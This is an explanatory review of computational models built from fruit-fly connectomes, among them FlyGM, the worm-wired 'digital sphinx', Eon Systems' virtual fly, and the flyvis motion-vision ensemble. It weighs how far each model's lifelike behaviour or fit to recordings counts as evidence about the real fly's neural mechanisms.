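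The demonstrator gives a mean and a spread for each command, and the simulation draws the actual value from them. FlyGM learned to give the same means and spreads for the same inputs. Its loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, plus a squared-error term whose weight shrank during training. After cloning, the team trained FlyGM further by reinforcement learning, which let it practise in situations its own actions led to.

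Flybody's controller, an ordinary network with four layers of 512 units, learned to copy estimates of real flies' movements. FlyGM then learned to copy that controller. The two networks give similar commands in similar situations, but only FlyGM includes a connectome.

In FlyGM, a trained encoder compresses 1,253 numbers about the body, its surroundings and its intended path into 32. Every sensory neuron in the map receives the same 32 numbers. A smell neuron therefore receives the same mixture of joint angles and images as a neuron in the eye, so the model's sensory neurons don't get the same inputs as their counterparts in the animal.

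Signals then spread through the fly's wiring, with connection strengths fixed by the synapse counts. Each simulated neuron holds 32 numbers instead of a voltage. It updates them using a small trained network shared by all the neurons and its own trained values, which stand in for unmeasured properties such as excitability. A trained decoder then turns the activity of the output neurons into 59 commands. FlyWire doesn't include the nerve cord, so the decoder also has to replace it.

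The wiring seems to help, because FlyGM steered more accurately than a rewired control. But FlyGM's success does not depend on accurate physiology. It treats glutamate and histamine as excitatory, although in the fly glutamate mostly inhibits, and photoreceptors use histamine to inhibit their targets.

The Tsinghua team also trained a version that ignored synapse counts and signs, giving every connection a strength of +1. In straight walking at 2 cm per second, its average angle error was 4.91 degrees, compared with 4.96 for the full model, so the trained parts could evidently make up for the lack of inhibitory connections. Signs and counts did matter on the sharpest turns, where its error was 11.00 degrees, compared with 8.29 for the full model.

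Neurons of the same broad class in FlyGM tended to have similar activity, which changed when the virtual fly slowed, paused or turned. A model with random connections showed no such grouping. The team describes FlyGM's patterns as consistent with published recordings from flies, but reports no numerical comparison with any recorded neuron. FlyGM represents each neuron's activity with 32 numbers, which the team reduced to one for plotting, and that one number may not correspond to anything an electrode or a microscope would measure.

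### The digital sphinx

In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton, Abe and colleagues tested how much can be inferred about a model's brain from realistic walking by building a model whose brain was certainly wrong. They gave flybody's body the nervous system of a roundworm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and has no legs. The worm's connectome has 302 neurons, of which 82 are sensory, 140 are motor and 80 connect other neurons.

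Brunton and colleagues set the strength of each connection from its number of synapses and its sign from the transmitter that the sending neuron releases, and never trained these values. At each moment, 148 signals encode the angles of the fly's legs and body and how fast they are changing. Each of the worm's 82 sensory neurons receives a fixed random mixture of all 148 signals, whether it normally detects touch, chemicals or posture. Activity then spreads through the worm's wiring to its motor neurons.

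The final stage is a trained network that turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 motors in the fly's legs. The network has a bottleneck in the middle that reduces its input to 16 numbers. Brunton and colleagues trained it to imitate the joint movements of real walking flies. The virtual fly walked very realistically, with joint angles and leg coordination like a real fly's.

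Brunton and colleagues call the model "scientifically meaningless". Worms move by wriggling rather than stepping, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in total. The simulated neurons were active in regular cycles as the fly walked, but Brunton and colleagues attribute this to the cyclic signals coming in from the legs. A researcher who saw only the neurons' activity might have mistaken it for evidence of a worm circuit that controls walking.

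Some simple algebra explains how the trained network could do all the work. Let s be the state of the fly's body, F(s) the commands that would keep it walking, and G(s) the activity that the worm's motor neurons produce in response to s. The trained network is a function D, and the fly will walk if

D(G(s)) = F(s)

for every state that comes up in walking. Such a D exists as long as G never gives the same activity for two states that need different commands. A flexible network can then learn at least a close approximation to it.

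For example, suppose a joint at angle s needs a force of −2s to bring it back to its resting position. If the middle network triples the angle, the decoder can multiply by −2/3. If it reverses the angle's sign and divides by five, the decoder can multiply by 10. Either way, the force is −2s. A middle network that squared the angle would fail, because the decoder would receive the same input for s and −s, which need opposite forces.

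Realistic walking therefore requires only that the middle network keep the information the decoder needs. Because the worm's neurons connect in loops, they also carry traces of earlier signals, which the decoder can use. Mixing 148 signals into 82 could lose information, but the joints of a walking fly move together, so their angles vary in far fewer than 148 independent ways. The bottleneck limits how much information gets through at once, but training determines what its 16 numbers represent, so it doesn't force the decoder to reflect the worm's biology either.

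Flybody's own walking controller supports this account. It links similar body signals to motors in the same simulated body without using any connectome, and the body still walks realistically. It isn't an exact control for the sphinx, because its network, training method and motor settings are different.

Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network could have worked as well as the worm's. They compare their model to reservoir computing, a technique in which engineers leave a recurrent network's random connections fixed and train only the part that reads out its activity. They argue that training the worm's synapses as well would have made the problem worse.

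eLife published *The digital sphinx* without revisions, together with three reviews. The first reviewer pointed out that Brunton and colleagues had not tested their claim about random networks, and suggested replacing the worm's wiring with a random network, a shuffled version of the wiring or some other simple system. Without these tests, the experiment can't show whether the worm's wiring contributed anything. The paper's main conclusion doesn't depend on them, though, because a model that walks like a fly without having a fly's nervous system is already a counterexample to inferring mechanism from behaviour.

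Two reviewers objected that the worm's wiring may not be arbitrary for this purpose. Worms crawl by sending waves along their bodies, so their circuits can produce rhythms, and walking needs a rhythm too. Training might have adapted a real worm rhythm to six legs. The third reviewer thought this would give the model some scientific meaning, since a fly's nervous system also has to convert simple rhythms into coordinated steps.

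The cycles in the sphinx's neurons don't settle whether the worm network generates its own rhythm, because signals from moving legs would produce cycles in almost any network. A more informative test would be to cut the body's signals and see whether the network kept oscillating, but Brunton and colleagues don't report one. Even if the network did have its own rhythm, the model and the fly would share only a very general feature, which wouldn't make any worm neuron the counterpart of a particular fly neuron.

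Walking may also be easy to copy. The first reviewer noted that the complexity of copying a stretch of recorded behaviour is unknown and possibly low, and asked for a measure of it. The third reviewer suspected that the worm's connectome would do worse at visual navigation or tracking a heading, which require a network to retain information, not just repeat a cycle. If so, the sphinx weakens inferences from steady walking more than it weakens inferences from behaviour in general. This also fits the contravariance principle, since easy tasks should have many solutions.

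The third reviewer's most important question was how anyone could have recognised the model as meaningless without knowing this from the start. If the middle network had been a fly's brain with sensible sensory connections, the walking would not have shown whether it was working correctly, and Brunton and colleagues offer no test that would. They advise building models with accurate links between neurons, muscles and sense organs, and using them to make predictions that experimenters can check in animals. The second reviewer wondered whether a meaningful solution might use fewer neurons than the sphinx's did, but nobody has shown that this would separate good models from bad ones.

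The sphinx doesn't show that all models of this kind are useless. The third reviewer worried that it would lead readers to dismiss the whole field, but Brunton and colleagues do not recommend doing so. The first reviewer mentioned a common defence of the method, that reinforcement learning can stand in for the tuning of an animal's nervous system during development. This defence is reasonable if the parts being tuned correspond to parts that development tunes, but the sphinx's decoder has no such counterpart in either animal.

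### Eon's "uploaded" fly

Brunton and colleagues released their paper about two weeks after Eon Systems announced its virtual fly in March 2026. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal". He wrote that it had "91% behavior accuracy" and was built from only four things: the graph of connections, their strengths taken from synapse counts, which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a simple rule for when a neuron fires. In his view, this showed how much information the brain's architecture contains.

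Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which appeared two days later, describes a system with more parts. Eon connected an existing brain simulation of about 140,000 neurons to a simulated body, NeuroMechFly. The system runs in steps of 15 milliseconds. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates sensory neurons known to detect them, and the brain model computes the response. The program then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, and passes it to ready-made controllers that move the body.

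In this system, one type of descending neuron sets forward speed, two types steer, and another starts grooming of the antennae. Feeding depends on a motor neuron for the proboscis, the fly's mouthpart. A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, many of which act in groups. Eon Systems compares its method to predicting a car's movement from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine.

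The video is weak evidence about the brain because the controllers, not the brain model, coordinate the six legs. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critical analysis of the announcement, points out that about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this work in a living fly, and that Eon simulated none of them. It argues that the video would look much the same if the connectome were replaced by a script with three rules: groom when dusty, feed on sugar, and otherwise walk forward.

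Andregg's list of four ingredients leaves out these controllers, which produced the most lifelike part of the video. He acknowledged that the body had not been scanned, that Eon could not trace the actual motor neurons, and that the fly could not form long-term memories. But neither he nor Eon's technical account explains what the 91% figure measures. Nobody can use it as evidence of even a behavioural match without knowing which behaviours Eon counted and what it compared them with.

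The technical account is much more cautious than the announcement. It describes the simulated visual activity as "decorative", because it had little effect on the fly's behaviour, and says Eon set the links between brain activity and movement by hand, somewhat arbitrarily. It also warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter the model was not "a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Turaga said any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly.

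Eon's model is still closer to a fly than the sphinx is. Its sugar signals enter through taste neurons, and its commands come from neurons that earlier experiments had linked to the same behaviours in real flies. The fly's own wiring connects the two groups, so a researcher could silence a neuron along that route in both the model and the animal and compare the effects. But a simulation without a body had already produced the brain model's responses to taste and touch, and adding the body provides little evidence about whether those responses are right.

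Andregg has since argued that uploading comes in degrees. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* replies that, by this standard, the brain model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body, and so was any other model with some anatomical wiring. "Upload" would then no longer imply that the model preserves the brain's causal mechanisms, the claim that made the announcement striking.

### Flies that play video games

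The game-playing demonstrations of September 2026 raised the same problem more sharply, because flies don't play video games. According to Gizmodo (2026), the developer Alex Wormuth connected the model to the shooting game Doom by having each frame stimulate the model's sensory neurons and mapping neural activity to the game's controls. When the player took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine neurons as a learning signal. Another developer, Jessica Paquette, connected the same map to Super Mario 64, and her video shows Mario jumping and repeatedly bumping into walls. HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* reports that other programmers used the map to move a virtual fly in Minecraft.

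A fly has no neuron for firing a gun, so the developer has to choose which neurons control which buttons, or train a program to choose. There is also no real fly playing the game to compare the model with, so even a high score would not show that the model matches a fly's behaviour. The dopamine signal has a biological basis, since dopamine helps flies learn from punishment. But the simulated network can learn from that signal only if the program also has a rule for how dopamine changes synapses, which a connectome doesn't provide.

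Mineault found that some of these projects used flexible controllers, which play the same role as the sphinx's decoder. Others trained the connectome itself with backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. The fly's wiring then serves mainly as the layout of a trainable network, and its final connection strengths may bear little relation to those in a fly. The Beat Saber model could play its one track with a fixed sequence of movements, because the notes always arrive at the same times.

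The new map that these projects used removes one of Eon's difficulties. It includes the nerve cord, so a simulation can send its signals through the neurons that drive a fly's muscles instead of relying on a ready-made walking controller. According to Mineault, a complete loop from sensation to movement through an intact connectome is still a research problem.

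## Simulating the fly's wiring without training it on behaviour

A modeller can also skip the training and take most of the physiological parameters from earlier measurements. If the model still behaves like a fly, the match is better evidence about mechanism than one produced by fitting the model to behaviour.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model with the right mechanism would match the animal 90% of the time. If training is so flexible that a model with the wrong mechanism would match just as often, a match is no evidence that the mechanism is right. *The digital sphinx* comes close to this case, since training made even a model with a worm's wiring walk like a fly. Now suppose that the modeller fixes the parameters beforehand, and that a wrong model would match only 10% of the time. A match is then nine times as likely if the mechanism is right as if it is wrong, so someone who had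 given the mechanism an even chance should now give it 90%.

An old experimental result can support a model as strongly as a new one if it played no part in building the model. But modellers who already know the result can unintentionally choose settings that reproduce it, so new experiments are safer tests.

Even in an untrained model, the modeller chooses which neurons to stimulate, which to read, and how strong a single synapse is. These choices weaken a result more if they could easily have produced it with the wrong wiring.

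### Predicting which neurons make a fly feed

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from FlyWire as leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. In this standard simplification, incoming spikes push a neuron's voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards a resting value, and the neuron fires if it reaches a threshold. For neuron i:

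dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

Here v is the voltage and g is the synaptic input currently acting on it. When neuron j fires, gᵢ changes 1.8 milliseconds later by

wⱼᵢ = (+1 or −1) × (number of synapses from j to i) × 0.275 mV

with +1 for an excitatory neuron and −1 for an inhibitory one. The resting voltage is −52 mV, the threshold is −45 mV, T is 20 ms and τ is 5 ms. After a spike, the voltage returns to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 ms. Every neuron has these same values, whatever its size, shape or type.

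A spike that arrives through ten synapses adds 2.75 mV to g. Because g fades while the voltage is still responding, the voltage rises by only about 0.43 mV, and the neuron needs a rise of 7 mV to fire. A single spike therefore needs at least about 160 synapses to make its target fire. With fewer synapses, several spikes have to arrive close together.

The 0.275 mV is the model's one free parameter. Shiu and colleagues took the other values from earlier recordings and models, but chose this one so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis when a fly starts to feed. They therefore fitted the model's basic response to sugar, but not the signal's path through the thousands of neurons in between, over which a single constant gives a modeller very little control.

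In the simulation, Shiu and colleagues made chosen sensory neurons fire at random times at a set average rate, and counted the spikes in MN9. They silenced a neuron by removing its output. They compared the results with those from living flies, in which they could activate or silence the same cell types with light.

The largest comparison was an activation screen of 106 cell types in the brain's feeding region. In the model, activating 11 of them made MN9 fire, and 10 of those 11 made real flies lift the proboscis. Only four of the other 95 did so in real flies. The model was right about 101 of the 106, or 95%, but predicting "no" every time would have scored 87%, because most cell types don't move the proboscis. The 10 out of 11 is more impressive, since a cell type picked at random had only a 13% chance of making flies lift the proboscis.

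Silencing gave a more balanced test. Shiu and colleagues silenced 11 cell types in thirsty flies and offered them water. The model predicted that six of these cell types were needed for the response, and five of the six were. It predicted that the other five were not needed, and this was correct for four of them. The team also imaged two cell types that responded to water in the model, and both responded in the fly.

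Two of the predictions would have been hard to guess. Earlier work had suggested that the Ir94e taste neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9, but too weakly to cancel a strong sugar signal, whereas bitter-sensing neurons could cancel it. As the model predicted, activating the Ir94e neurons in living flies made the flies less likely to extend the proboscis to dilute sugar but did not stop them responding to concentrated sugar. Activating the bitter-sensing neurons did stop the response to concentrated sugar.

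The other surprise came from the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a neuron called aBN1, the first with 103 synapses and the second with 78. In the simulation, only the first group strongly excited aBN1, and imaging in flies showed the same, though anyone reading the wiring diagram would expect both groups to excite it. In the model, three inhibitory neurons block the second group's signal, but nobody has yet tested this explanation in a fly.

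Shiu and colleagues checked 164 predictions in total and found that 91% held, or 84% excluding the activation screen. If Eon's unexplained 91% comes from this result, it measures how often a model was right about particular neurons and taste signals, not how closely a virtual fly behaves like a real one.

The failures in the activation screen involved neurons that were either inhibitory or neuromodulatory. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but had no such effect in the model. Phantom inhibits a second inhibitory neuron, which inhibits a neuron that drives MN9. Shiu and colleagues suggest that Phantom works by removing this inhibition. In the simulation, every neuron is silent until something stimulates it, so there is no inhibition to remove. Another cell type, Usnea, mattered in the fly but not in the model, which has no neuropeptides (small proteins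 that act as slower chemical signals). When the team blocked a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the effect resembled silencing the neuron.

These results depend little on the choice of constant. When the constant was 30% lower or higher, and the sensory input was adjusted to compensate, accuracy was still 85% or 88%, respectively. The assumption that glutamate is inhibitory matters more, because without it bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding. With shuffled connection weights, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all of them with the real weights, although the real wiring had an advantage because the constant had been tuned on it. There was also little freedom to choose the inputs and readouts, because anatomists had already identified the taste neurons and MN9.

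However, Shiu and colleagues chose two circuits that biologists already understood well, with clear inputs and outputs inside the brain. The 91% figure is weak evidence about circuits that depend on constant background activity or neuromodulators. The researchers also don't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate. They found a coarse component match, covering which cell types respond and which ones matter.

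### Adding the nerve cord and a body

Minnick and colleagues kept all of these parameters, including the 0.275 mV, and applied them to a map of another fly's brain and nerve cord, which has 172,433 neurons. They chose 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour and wrote down the criteria for success in advance. Stimulating the start of a pathway had to affect its target in a way that agreed with what the pathway does in a fly, and the effect had to be less than half as large in a rewired control.

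Seven of the 15 passed. Two were the sugar and bitter pathways to MN9, two carried signals about looming objects to the giant fibre, one activated the front legs as in grooming, and two were for steering. Pathways that supplied at least 2% of their target's input synapses could drive it, while those that supplied 0.03% or less could not.

The sugar pathway responded only weakly. MN9 fired 1.9 times a second when the sugar neurons fired at 200 Hz, and not at all at 100 Hz, the rate at which Shiu and colleagues had tuned their model to respond strongly. Water alone had no effect on MN9, though it makes a thirsty fly extend its proboscis. Evidently, a constant tuned on one map doesn't work as well on another. The software that detects synapses may be partly responsible, since it found about 37 outgoing synapses per Kenyon cell, the main type of neuron in the mushroom body, compared with about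 200 in an earlier map.

The model's two passes on the steering tests are doubtful. In a walking fly, a descending neuron called DNa02 turns the animal towards its own side by shortening the strides of the legs there. In the model, the leg neurons were already silent, so DNa02 couldn't lower their activity and raised it instead. This met the written criterion, which required only more activity on the stimulated side, but it would turn the simulated body the wrong way. When Minnick and colleagues gave every neuron some random background input, DNa02 lowered the activity on its own side, but the effect narrowly missed the threshold they had set. The same background input pushed the sugar response below its threshold.

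The team then connected the network to NeuroMechFly with two hand-written rules. The first converts smells and approaching objects into firing rates for sensory neurons. The second uses the firing of leg motor neurons to set the size of each leg's steps, while NeuroMechFly's ready-made controller produces the stepping. Twenty simulated flies searched nine arenas with 32 odour sources, most of them behind walls. They reached 95% of the sources, compared with 18% with rewired connections and 11% without the mushroom body.

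The second rule also determines which way the fly turns. It compares the smell on the left and right of the head and multiplies the result by a single number from the network. That number is the activity of the mushroom body's output neurons that promote approach, minus the activity of those that promote avoidance. In a test arena with three sources, flies without a mushroom body reached none, but the same flies reached all three when the researchers fixed the number at 1.44. The real wiring supplies a suitable number and the shuffled wiring doesn't, but a constant works just as well, so the success in the arenas is weak evidence about how a fly's brain finds food. Minnick and colleagues say that they have not shown that the connectome computes the turn.

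The network's response to smells was also wrong. In a real fly, 5 to 10% of Kenyon cells respond to an odour, but in the model 68% did, and about as many stayed active after the odour had gone. A single recording session would have ruled out this smell code, yet the simulated flies reached nearly every odour source with it.

Minnick and colleagues brought the code into the fly's range by reducing the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value. They fitted this value to produce a realistic code, but they did not fit the code's effect on learning. They simulated punishment by weakening active synapses from Kenyon cells to output neurons. With the corrected code, simulated flies punished while smelling an odour later avoided it, and those punished without the odour still approached it. With the original code, both groups avoided it, because the Kenyon cells were active with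 or without the odour. Experimenters could test the prediction that a fly whose Kenyon cells are active without an odour should learn to avoid the odour even if the punishment never coincides with it.

One result in the simulated body doesn't depend on the rule for odours. With all the turning rules switched off, the researchers stimulated another steering neuron, DNa01, on one side at a time. The body turned towards the stimulated side, as a real fly would, by 116 degrees on the left and 150 on the right. With rewired networks, it turned the same way whichever side they stimulated. Turning the correct way both times needed some background activity from the smell receptors, without which the left neuron turned the body the wrong way. The researchers therefore still had some influence over the result, but far less than over the search for food.

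### A circuit that produces the walking rhythm

Brunton's group, which built the sphinx, looked for the source of the walking rhythm in the fly's wiring instead of borrowing a ready-made controller. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) simulated 4,604 neurons from the part of the male nerve cord that controls the front legs. Each simulated neuron's firing rate stays at zero until its input passes a threshold, then rises and levels off.

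Each neuron has four unknown parameters: a threshold, a sensitivity to input, a maximum rate and a time constant. For every run, the researchers drew all 18,416 values at random from plausible ranges, and made larger neurons harder to excite. A result that appears in most runs can't depend on a lucky choice of values within those ranges.

Pugliese and colleagues gave a steady input to each of 933 excitatory descending neurons in turn, and scored how rhythmically the leg motor neurons responded, from 0 to 1. Only 37 had an average score above 0.5. The two highest-scoring neurons were the left and right DNg100, which other researchers had already shown to start forward walking, even in headless flies. The model was not built to favour DNg100, so this is a real success, although biologists knew the answer beforehand.

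The simulation also made two new predictions. The first was that stronger stimulation of DNg100 would speed up the rhythm. In seven headless flies, brighter light on the same neurons did produce faster stepping, but the difference between the two brighter settings was not statistically significant. The second came from the model's high scores for DNb08, a cell type whose function nobody had studied. Activating it in headless flies made the legs move rhythmically, though the movements looked more like searching or flailing than walking. The team didn't test any low-scoring neurons in flies, so nobody knows how many sources of rhythm the simulation missed.

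To find the circuit responsible, Pugliese and colleagues removed neurons one at a time and kept each removal if the motor neurons still scored at least 0.5. In 636 of 1,024 repeats with different random parameters, the same three neurons remained between DNg100 and the motor neurons. DNg100 excites E1, which excites E2. E2 then excites an inhibitory neuron, I1, which shuts down both E1 and E2. Without input from E2, I1 falls silent too, and DNg100 can start the cycle again.

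The procedure guarantees that the remaining neurons will produce a rhythm, but which neurons remain can vary, so the evidence comes from finding the same ones repeatedly. Using the procedure on the map of a female's nerve cord again left E1 and E2, but with a different inhibitory neuron and one extra excitatory one. In the full network, silencing E1 or E2 stopped the rhythm, while silencing I1 did not, because other inhibitory neurons took over.

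The modellers' choices affect some of these findings more than others. They automatically adjusted the input strength until 5 to 500 neurons were active, which could change how many descending neurons passed the screen but would not by itself create a rhythm. The simulated rhythm was about as fast as a real fly's steps, but its speed depends directly on the range chosen for the time constants, so the match is weak evidence for the model. The model also partly determines the circuit's form. Pugliese and colleagues point out that simple units like theirs, which rarely connect to themselves, need at least two excitatory neurons and one inhibitory neuron to oscillate. Some real neurons can fire in rhythmic bursts by themselves, and if E1 or E2 is one of them, the fly may produce its rhythm in another way.

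The simplest check would be to silence E1 or E2 in a walking fly. Pugliese and colleagues predict that this would stop the rhythm that DNg100 drives, but the experiment needs new breeding lines that label only those neurons. *Central versus peripheral neural control of a coordinated walking pattern in Drosophila*, from a second group, reports behavioural evidence that each leg has its own rhythm generator, based on flies with reduced sensation in their legs. Flybody's controller has no such generators.

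The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* describes a five-neuron circuit that Salil Bidaye's group at the Max Planck Florida Institute for Neuroscience found by tracing the wiring from descending neurons that start, reverse or stop walking. Only one of the five neurons is among the three that Pugliese and colleagues found, and two are in a larger circuit that the simulations found for DNb08. Bidaye's circuit includes a route by which each side could inhibit the other, which might explain how left and right legs alternate. The simulated legs showed no such coordination, which Bidaye took as a sign that the three-neuron circuit is "not the whole story". Ronald Calabrese of Emory University noted that Bidaye's method might also have missed neurons, because it followed only direct connections.

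### Different scores, different circuits

Some of this disagreement may come from what each group required of its circuit. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) ran two searches for small sets of neurons in the walking simulation that Pugliese and colleagues had released. The first used the original criterion, an average rhythm score of at least 0.5 among the active motor neurons. The second required at least half as many motor neurons to oscillate as in the full network. The searches were otherwise the same, and both had to keep DNg100 and the 144 motor neurons.

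Beyond those, the best solution for the original score kept ten neurons and the best for breadth kept four. The two sets contained eleven different neurons in total and shared only three, including E1 and E2. I1 was in neither set. Which set is called "the circuit for walking" therefore depends on what is counted as walking.

The size of the difference is less certain. Mahdavi and colleagues also confirmed that E1, E2 and I1 are enough to satisfy the original score, so a search that ended with ten neurons had not found the smallest set. Some of the seven neurons that appeared only in that solution may be unnecessary. If the three-neuron circuit replaces the ten-neuron one, the two solutions share two neurons out of five. The breadth score was also easy to satisfy, since about one oscillating motor neuron could be enough.

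The answer also depends on how much loss of rhythm a researcher will accept. When Mahdavi and colleagues allowed an average loss of 0.05 on the rhythm score, the published trio was the only set of three neurons they found that passed. At 0.10, there were at least two alternatives, one of which replaced I1 with the inhibitory neuron from the female's circuit. E1 and E2 are therefore much better supported than any particular inhibitory partner. Neither score requires the six legs to move in a coordinated order, as they must for a fly to walk.

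## Training a model with the fly's wiring to detect motion

The untrained simulations needed assumed values for everything a connectome leaves out. Another option is to train these values until the network can do a job that biologists think the real circuit does. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) did this for motion vision in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They produced flyvis, an ensemble of fifty models with the same wiring.

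The training used no recordings from neurons, so if the models' units respond as the fly's neurons do, that is much better evidence about the fly than good performance at the task is.

### Building and training flyvis

Each facet of a fly's eye has a column of neurons behind it, and neighbouring columns contain nearly the same cell types with nearly the same connections. Lappalainen and colleagues worked from partial reconstructions of the optic lobe, the part of the brain behind the eye. People had already assigned about 830 of the 1,801 reconstructed neurons to columns, and a program estimated where the others belonged. The team then treated all columns as identical and repeated the average pattern of connections across 721 of them. The finished network has 64 cell types, 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections.

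Some of the wiring needed correcting by hand. According to the supplement to *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, the reconstruction did not fully capture a lopsidedness in the connections from Tm9 cells to T5 cells, which detect the motion of dark edges. The team substituted a smooth curve centred where anatomists had reported the connections. The correction came from anatomy, not recordings, but a cell needs such lopsided inputs to detect direction.

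Many neurons in this part of the brain signal with graded voltages instead of spikes. In flyvis, each neuron's voltage follows the equation introduced earlier for a simulated neuron, and its output equals its voltage when positive and zero otherwise. The only outside input is the light reaching the photoreceptors. The wiring map gives the synapse counts, and data on which genes each cell type uses give most of the signs. Training sets the time constants, the resting levels and the strength per synapse.

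All neurons of one type share a time constant and a resting level, and all connections from one type to another share a strength per synapse. Ten synapses from an Mi1 cell to a T4 cell therefore have twice the effect of five, but five synapses from a Tm3 cell to the same T4 cell may have a stronger or weaker effect than five from the Mi1 cell. One huge neuron, CT1, counts as two types because its branches work independently. The model therefore has 65 time constants, 65 resting levels and 604 synapse strengths, for a total of 734 free parameters.

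If any neuron could connect to any other, a network of this size would have about 2.2 billion parameters. Treating the columns as identical reduces the number to about 3 million. Most of the remaining reduction comes from the wiring map, combined with the assumption that a connection's strength is proportional to its synapse count.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained the model to estimate optic flow, the speed and direction of motion at each point in an image. They used 23 sequences from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film for which the true motion is known. They converted the frames to greyscale, reduced them to 721 points and fed them to the simulated photoreceptors. A decoder estimated the optic flow from the activity of 34 cell types. Over about 250,000 steps, training adjusted the decoder and the 734 parameters together to bring the estimates closer to the true motion.

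The decoder has 7,427 trained values, ten times as many as the network it reads, according to the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper. In the digital sphinx, a trained decoder could do nearly all the computation. Lappalainen and colleagues limited theirs by giving it the neurons' activity at only one instant. It can't compare two frames, so it depends on neurons whose activity already reflects what happened earlier.

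This precaution is useful but incomplete, because any network of slow-reacting neurons carries traces of earlier frames. Lappalainen and colleagues also built networks with the real wiring and random parameters, and trained only the decoder. These did worse at the task than the fully trained models, but Referee 2 called the improvement from full training "relatively minor" compared with how well an ordinary image-processing network could do.

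### Agreement with recordings from flies

Lappalainen and colleagues compared the models with 26 published studies of the fly's visual neurons. The first comparison concerned whether each cell type responds more to light or to dark. They showed every model a bright disc and a dark disc on a grey background and calculated an index for each cell type:

(r_light − r_dark) / (r_light + r_dark)

where r is the size of the peak response. A positive value means that the cell prefers light. Biologists had established the preference of 32 cell types, and the ensemble's median was right for all 32. The single model with the lowest task error was right for 30. Guessing would give about 16.

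Most of this success comes from the wiring, not the training, since the networks with random parameters also predicted the preferences well. Photoreceptors become more active in light and inhibit the L1 and L2 cells behind them, so L1 and L2 prefer dark. L1 inhibits Mi1, which therefore prefers light, while L2 excites Tm1, which therefore prefers dark. Knowing the main connections and their signs is often enough to work out a cell's preference, whatever the exact strengths.

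Training mattered for the second comparison, which used edges moving in twelve directions. In flies, T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, and each has four subtypes that respond most strongly to different directions. The ensemble correctly predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges, that T5 cells detect moving dark ones, and that the nine main cell types supplying their input do not detect direction. The shape of a cell's inputs wasn't enough to predict whether it detects motion, since only 12 of the 19 cell types with lopsided inputs from several columns did so in the models.

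The match was weaker for T5 than for T4. In many models, T5 cells also responded to moving bright edges, unlike real T5 cells. Lappalainen and colleagues replied to the referees that this response was very weak in models whose cells had the correct preferences for light or dark and for direction. This is true of the selected models, but someone studying an unfamiliar circuit would not know which models to select.

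The team also examined how the T4 cells detected direction. Fast excitation reached the cell at the centre of its receptive field, and slower inhibition, mainly from Mi4 cells, reached it from one side. An edge moving in the null direction first triggered the inhibition, which then cancelled the excitation. The models suppressed responses to motion in the null direction but did not enhance responses to motion in the preferred direction. This agrees with voltage recordings by Eyal Gruntman, a co-author of the flyvis paper, and colleagues, but not with the results of Haag and colleagues, who found both effects in living flies.

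Lappalainen and colleagues say experimenters disagree largely because some measured voltage and others measured calcium. The model's equation may also bias flyvis against enhancement. Each neuron adds up its inputs, and Lappalainen and colleagues acknowledge that they left out nonlinear synapses, which could make two signals together stronger than their sum. The absence of enhancement in flyvis is therefore weak evidence that it is absent in the fly.

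At Referee 4's request, Lappalainen and colleagues ran silencing tests on flyvis. They set to zero the outputs of several cell types that feed T4, the same ones that James Strother and colleagues had blocked in living flies in 2017. As in the fly, silencing Mi1 abolished the response of T4c cells (the subtype that prefers upward motion), silencing Tm3 reduced it, and silencing Mi9 had no effect. Silencing Mi4 left a response in both the fly and the model, but the model's response lasted too long. These results support a component match for several cells at once, but they are averages over only those models in which T4c already had the correct tuning.

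The researchers also chose which models to show in the comparisons. An early draft used the single best-performing model to illustrate the cells' detailed responses. Referee 4 pointed out that this model's L1 and L2 cells responded in one phase, whereas real ones respond in two. The team found the two-phase response in other models and replaced the single model with an average over the best-performing group. An average is probably more reliable than one model, but the team chose it after seeing the mismatch. After the change, Tm4 cells still responded to brief flashes with the wrong sign.

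### One wiring diagram, three kinds of T4c cell

The fifty models differ only through chance in their training, such as the order of the clips and random changes to the clips' brightness and orientation. Lappalainen and colleagues told the referees that the models also started from different random values, but according to the published methods they all started from the same values. Either way, the models have identical wiring and were trained on the same task.

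To find out how alike the results were, the team played the same film clips to all fifty and recorded one T4c cell in each. They then used a program to place models with similar responses close together on a two-dimensional map, and looked for clusters. There were three:

| T4c cells in the group | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Prefer upward motion, as in the fly | 5.297 |
| Prefer downward motion | 5.316 |
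| Prefer no direction | 5.357 |

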